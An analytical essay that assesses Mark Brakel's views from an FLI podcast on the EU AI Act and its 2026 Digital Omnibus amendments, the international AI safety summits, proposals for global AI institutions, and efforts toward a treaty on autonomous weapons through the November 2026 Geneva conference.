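Brakel called the Act's treatment of exports a mistake. He said a company in Slovakia that sells an AI system to Uganda can ignore the Act completely, and he worried that European firms would supply surveillance tools to authoritarian governments. The gap remains because Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies anywhere that sell AI in the EU but doesn't cover a company merely because it is European. A separate EU law requires export licences for some surveillance technology, so the Slovak company may not be quite as free as he suggested.

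Brakel had no objection to leaving military AI out of the Act. EU members that belong to NATO disagreed about autonomy in weapons, and he thought negotiators would never have reached a deal if they had tried to include military AI. His position was sensible, and FLI gave up little because it was already working on a separate weapons treaty.

Asked about the Act's strengths and weaknesses, Brakel also defended the lawmakers. He said people blame the EU for delays and complicated exemptions that are usually caused by lobbying from big American companies. He was right that those companies lobbied hard, but he left out the Europeans' role. Three European governments, backed by Sweden's Ericsson and Germany's SAP, put forward the most serious challenge to the rules for model makers.

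### Under-regulation, over-regulation and the Digital Omnibus

Docker asked why Brakel worried more about too little regulation than too much. Brakel's reasons were partly political. He said the first AI law gets attention and celebration, but if lawmakers later find they "missed something really big", they have to come back with a revision that the press ignores. He thought an over-strict law was easier to live with because lawmakers could roll it back, even if that took a couple of decades, and society would get the benefits late.

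Docker gave the usual reply that bad rules also last. Companies hire staff to comply with them and regulators get used to enforcing them, so a rule can outlive its purpose. Brakel accepted this but again gave more weight to the risk of extinction.

The EU has since provided a test. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the AI Act, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. That was six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the changes, including:

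- Later deadlines. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.
- Lighter duties. Fewer systems count as safety components, machinery gets separate rules, and companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to take measures that support it.
- New bans. Companies may not offer AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026.
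- More power for the AI Office, which now also supervises some products that model makers build on their own models.

In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which had made compliance harder than expected. This is a problem for Brakel's "constructive ambiguity", because a broadly worded law leaves the detail to standards, and if these aren't ready, companies can fairly say that they don't know what to do.

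Others thought the EU was giving in to industry. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argued that the omnibus "should not have happened", since some of the main safeguards had not yet started to apply. A news report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre traced the wider simplification drive to businesses' complaints about overlapping rules and red tape. Both explanations are probably partly right, since late standards gave companies a good argument for a delay that many wanted anyway.

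The episode counts against Docker's objection, because lawmakers loosened the Act in about eight months, far sooner than the couple of decades Brakel had allowed for. But they mostly changed dates, and White & Case told its clients that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required". The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) had warned in February that settling for a delay would "postpone meaningful reform to a vague future fitness check". Companies that thought the high-risk rules were badly designed still have to follow most of them eventually.

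The ban on "nudification" apps also counts against Brakel's claim that a missed risk is hard to add later. The 2024 Act had no specific ban on these apps, and lawmakers added one two years later. But conditions were unusually good, because the victims were identifiable, the public had little sympathy for the apps, and lawmakers had a bill that had to pass before August. A danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet, such as AI escaping human control, would probably be harder to add.

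The parts of the Act that Brakel cared about most largely survived the Omnibus, which left the main duties of model makers in place. His worry about under-regulation applies better to the rules for high-risk systems. The Act generally doesn't cover a high-risk system already on the market when these rules start, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that the delay to these rules could leave some of the most sensitive systems permanently outside the law. An employer could buy a hiring tool in 2027, before the new deadline, and use it for years without the tool ever having to meet the high-risk rules.

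## Summits, international institutions and a treaty on autonomous weapons

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI that companies build and use outside the EU, and Brakel also wanted agreements between governments. On the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast, he was upbeat about the Bletchley Park summit. Twenty-eight countries had put out a statement recognising that AI could cause catastrophic harm, which he called a milestone. The American commerce secretary had announced a government institute for AI safety research. South Korea had agreed to host another summit in six months, as FLI had recommended in September, and France would host one in a year.

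The British civil service impressed him too. Two weeks earlier he had attended a roundtable at the British embassy in Washington, where diplomats explained AI safety to American agencies. He assumed that other British embassies were doing the same, and said that a bureaucracy, once it starts working on an issue, reaches far more people than a small community of academics can. He guessed that AI had become one of governments' top five issues.

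He also warned against celebrating too early, saying it remained to be seen whether countries could agree at the next summit on binding law and an agency to enforce it.

### China's invitation

Britain at first invited China only to the first day of the summit. About three days before it began, Britain also invited China to the second day, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a smaller meeting. FLI had strongly recommended involving China. Brakel reasoned that misuse and loss of control threaten every country, so governments can discuss them even if they disagree about most other AI policy. He also feared that China and the United States would each gather allies and write separate rules. He liked seeing the two countries share a platform, and doubted that this would have happened at a summit in Beijing or Washington.

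Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had publicly asked him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing sees AI as a tool of state control and that nobody could expect it to keep to any agreement made at the summit. Her first claim is hard to dispute, and Brakel himself mentioned Chinese rules that require AI output to conform to the government's values. But the Bletchley statement was not binding, so Britain had little to lose if China ignored it.

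China has since been fairly willing to sign AI pledges and declarations. The Chinese company Zhipu joined the safety pledges in Seoul in 2024, and China's government supported the Paris declaration in 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to join. But signing required little of China, and neither document shows whether Truss is right that China would break a real agreement.

### Three jobs for international institutions

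Docker asked which existing organisation an AI body should copy. Brakel thought the world needed several functions, perhaps in different places:

- Shared development. Governments would take part in building advanced AI and supervise it, much as European countries jointly run CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They wouldn't need a single site, since AI doesn't need a particle accelerator.
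- Agreement on the science. People at Bletchley kept proposing a version of the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research. Brakel was "not too excited", given how climate policy has gone. He wanted something quicker, which industry couldn't undermine by waving one or two papers around.
- Enforcement. He thought this would probably be the hardest.

AI companies have less reason to join a shared laboratory modelled on CERN than physicists had to join CERN itself. No single European country could easily afford CERN's machines, whereas AI companies already have the computers, staff and customers. Brakel's solution was a hard limit on computing power for everyone outside the project. Someone would have to enforce that limit, so the laboratory would depend on the enforcement body that he considered hardest to create.

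Docker asked about a national version, in which an American president promises to build AI safely before a company does. Brakel joked that he would rather call it an Apollo project than a Manhattan Project, and said he would much prefer several countries to work together. Docker pointed out that the leading AI companies, which had also started out promising to be the safe ones, had probably sped up the race, and that a government project could easily do the same.

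Governments have made the most progress in agreeing on the science. After Bletchley, they commissioned an International AI Safety Report, which came out in January 2025. Bello (2025), who led FLI's work on the summits, wrote that 100 independent experts produced it with the backing of 30 countries, the OECD, the UN and the EU. The report took little more than a year, while full IPCC assessments usually come five to seven years apart. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also created a 40-member scientific panel on AI that reports every year. The panel covers only non-military AI and summarises evidence without telling governments what to do. The United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026. Brakel has therefore got much of the speed he wanted, but governments may still not act on the reports.

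The enforcement body does not exist. In October 2026, some 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international organisation to set containment rules for AI models and keep a register of serious security incidents. A month earlier, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had signed an accord with President Trump and agreed to some safer practices (Landymore 2026, *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*), but the scientists evidently didn't think that was enough.

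### Leading countries or every country

Brakel wanted to start both shared development and enforcement with the countries that expose everyone else to the most risk, and add others later. He thought getting all 193 UN members to agree from the beginning would take too long. He took the same approach in September 2026, when he called for technology that would let China and the United States check each other's compliance.

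The case for including every country is that they all share the danger. If a few AI powers write the rules, they will tend to protect their own industries, and countries that join later will have to accept the existing rules. Brakel saw merit in this argument. He compared AI to nuclear weapons, since people in countries without such weapons would still suffer in a nuclear winter, even though they were never consulted about the weapons.

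Docker asked whether it is ethical to build such a technology without most people's consent. Brakel didn't think people have a general right to veto inventions. When someone invented the wheel, he said, everyone else had to adapt. But he thought a serious risk of harm changes this, and that AI developers should go ahead only once other people have agreed. He had walked past protesters at Bletchley and thought their anger was justified.

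He had fewer ideas about how people would give that agreement. He pointed to the summit and to a new UN advisory body, which included FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both consist of officials and experts, and he admitted that they were far from proper consultation. Starting with the leading countries would also delay the consultation he wanted, possibly until after the dangerous systems exist.

### What came after Bletchley

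The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to identify the risks of their models, say what level of risk would be too high, and pause if they couldn't bring the risk below that level. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, ten countries and the EU also agreed that their AI safety institutes would cooperate as a network. In a statement, the Future of Life Institute (2024) called for the institutes to appoint a coordinator and prepare the way for an international agency.

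Brakel welcomed the companies' promises but told Euronews that "goodwill alone is not sufficient". He said that companies that meant their promises should support writing them into law. That was a good test, and several signatories have since weakened their promises to pause.

The Paris summit in February 2025 went badly for people who shared Brakel's concerns. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and focused it on investment. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks held in hotels around the city, while the new International AI Safety Report was given a back room. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, as Stanford HAI noted.

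*The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) reports that sixty signatories backed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance", and FLI partly agreed. Tegmark told a columnist published in the Deccan Herald that ambiguous pledges were a step backwards.

Brakel's next recorded event was the smaller Singapore conference of April 2025. The participants, who included researchers from the United States and China, drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities on assessing AI risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The list is roughly the common ground Brakel had hoped to find with China, although it is an agreement among experts about what to study.

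India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In its recommendations, the Future of Life Institute (2026) praised India's "clear focus on impact", as it had praised France's "clear focus on Action" a year before. Dozens of countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI, but it was voluntary, like the main agreements in Seoul and Paris.

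Brakel was right that Bletchley would not be a one-off, but he was too hopeful about where the summits would lead. He expected the next ones to take up binding law and new agencies. The hosts moved towards investment and development instead, and governments found it easy to keep meeting once they had to commit to little.

### The case against autonomous weapons

Brakel began by explaining why armed forces want autonomous weapons. They are fast, and an army whose enemy has them will fear losing every exchange if a human has to approve each shot. Soldiers are also expensive, and the public turns against a war when they die. He personally thought such weapons would help small states and armed groups, which can't afford fighter jets but can adapt cheap drones and copy software. Ukraine's use of cheap drones against Russian tanks and ships suggests that he was right about the drones, though people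 still fly many of them.

His moral objection came from a story told by Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about military technology. Scharre was on a hill in Afghanistan when the Taliban sent a girl of six or seven to scout his position. Scharre felt he couldn't shoot her, but Brakel said an autonomous weapon would have, because the laws of war have no age limit and made her a legitimate target.

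The story is powerful but proves less than Brakel suggested. The laws of war would at most have permitted the shot, not required it, and engineers could program a weapon never to fire at children. The story does show that soldiers rely on judgement that nobody has written down, and that engineers can program only the exceptions they think of beforehand.

Brakel also worried about accountability. Suppose a soldier presses a button and releases 10,000 drones, and one of them kills a man who has raised his hands to surrender. Brakel doubted that a court could fairly hold the soldier responsible for that death, or for what an autonomous submarine does months after its launch. One could argue that commanders should answer for any weapon they release without knowing what it will do, though a court would probably struggle to prove what they knew.

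He was most afraid of an accidental war between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Both might deploy autonomous systems at scale, and one system might mistake a ray of sunlight for an attack. The systems would then fight for several seconds at machine speed, and by the time people understood what had happened, one side might have lost so much that it felt it had to retaliate. Something similar nearly happened in 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. An officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm.

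Some soldiers want autonomous weapons because they have seen friends die. Brakel thought they were picturing a war like the American one against Islamic State, in which only their own side has the technology. Against an equal enemy, both sides would have it, which brings a risk of escalation. He also worried about terrorists using drones to pick out members of an ethnic group, so he thought weapons that target people were worse than those that target tanks or ships.

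The Future of Life Institute's guide for diplomats (2024) makes a similar distinction. It proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and restrict where and for how long armies could use others.

### Whether a treaty works without the great powers

Docker asked whether a treaty would matter if China or the United States didn't sign. Brakel said it would, partly because other countries make these weapons too. He named Turkey, which could export them to anyone, and worried about the effect on North Africa. He said a treaty might also give China and the United States ideas and language for a quiet agreement of their own.

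His main example was the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined, but it publicly promised not to use such mines outside the Korean Peninsula, which he attributed to pressure from the new norm.

The example was accurate when he gave it, but the norm was already less secure than he implied. Trump had dropped the American limits on anti-personnel mines in 2020, and Biden had restored them in 2022. In 2024 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine, and the following year Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. The treaty did influence the United States, which never joined, but it was weakest when countries thought they might have to fight, which is when a treaty on autonomous weapons would matter most.

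The two biggest powers also don't always need a treaty before they can agree. In November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, though there was no treaty on autonomous weapons to draw on. Their agreement covered a small part of what Brakel feared in the Taiwan Strait.

### The UN votes and the failure in Geneva

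Brakel told Docker that a UN resolution on autonomous weapons had passed with "I think, six no votes and over 160 yes votes". He was off by one no vote. A General Assembly committee had approved the resolution the day before by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists the five opponents as Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. China abstained. The full Assembly adopted the resolution that December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

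Brakel made the resolution sound a bit stronger than it was. He said it tasked the UN Secretary-General with identifying all the options for regulation, but it asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views and report on them. The United States could vote for that without wanting a treaty.

A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, but abstentions rose to 15. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the Baltic states among the countries abstaining. None of these six had abstained or voted against the year before. The soldiers' argument was strongest for these countries, since they were either fighting Russia or preparing in case they had to.

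States that oppose a treaty argue that humanitarian law is sufficient. It already requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. The United States has also argued for years that more precise weapons could spare civilians, so a broad ban might lead to more deaths. It prefers guidelines, which governments can revise as the technology changes. The Red Cross replies that existing law doesn't deal well enough with the specific risks of these weapons. The American argument is strongest for a system that attacks ships in open water and weakest for a swarm that hunts individual people, so it is a better argument against a total ban than against the kind of treaty FLI proposes.

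In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross called for a treaty by 2026, which Brakel cited as a sign of growing agreement. The decisive meeting was the review conference that the 128 parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons held in Geneva in November 2026. Its chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding agreement, while the United States offered five years of talks towards a non-binding one (The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement halfway through the week.

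The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night. At about two in the morning it still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. The countries agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but the outcome is not in dispute. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, and the Secretary-General's target date will pass without a treaty.

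Tegmark, speaking for FLI, blamed the consensus rule for "an empty agreement". That partly supports Brakel's preference for small groups over universal ones. But the United States also worked to weaken the text, and any group of leading AI countries would have to include the United States.

Supporters of a treaty can still negotiate one elsewhere. Human Rights Watch (2024) had already recommended the General Assembly, where a few states can't block negotiations so easily. The landmine treaty came about in a similar way, after governments failed to get a ban through the same Geneva convention. A treaty reached this way would be the kind Brakel defended in 2023, with many members but probably not Russia or the United States. It might also lack Turkey, the exporter he most wanted to restrain, which abstained in both 2023 and 2024.
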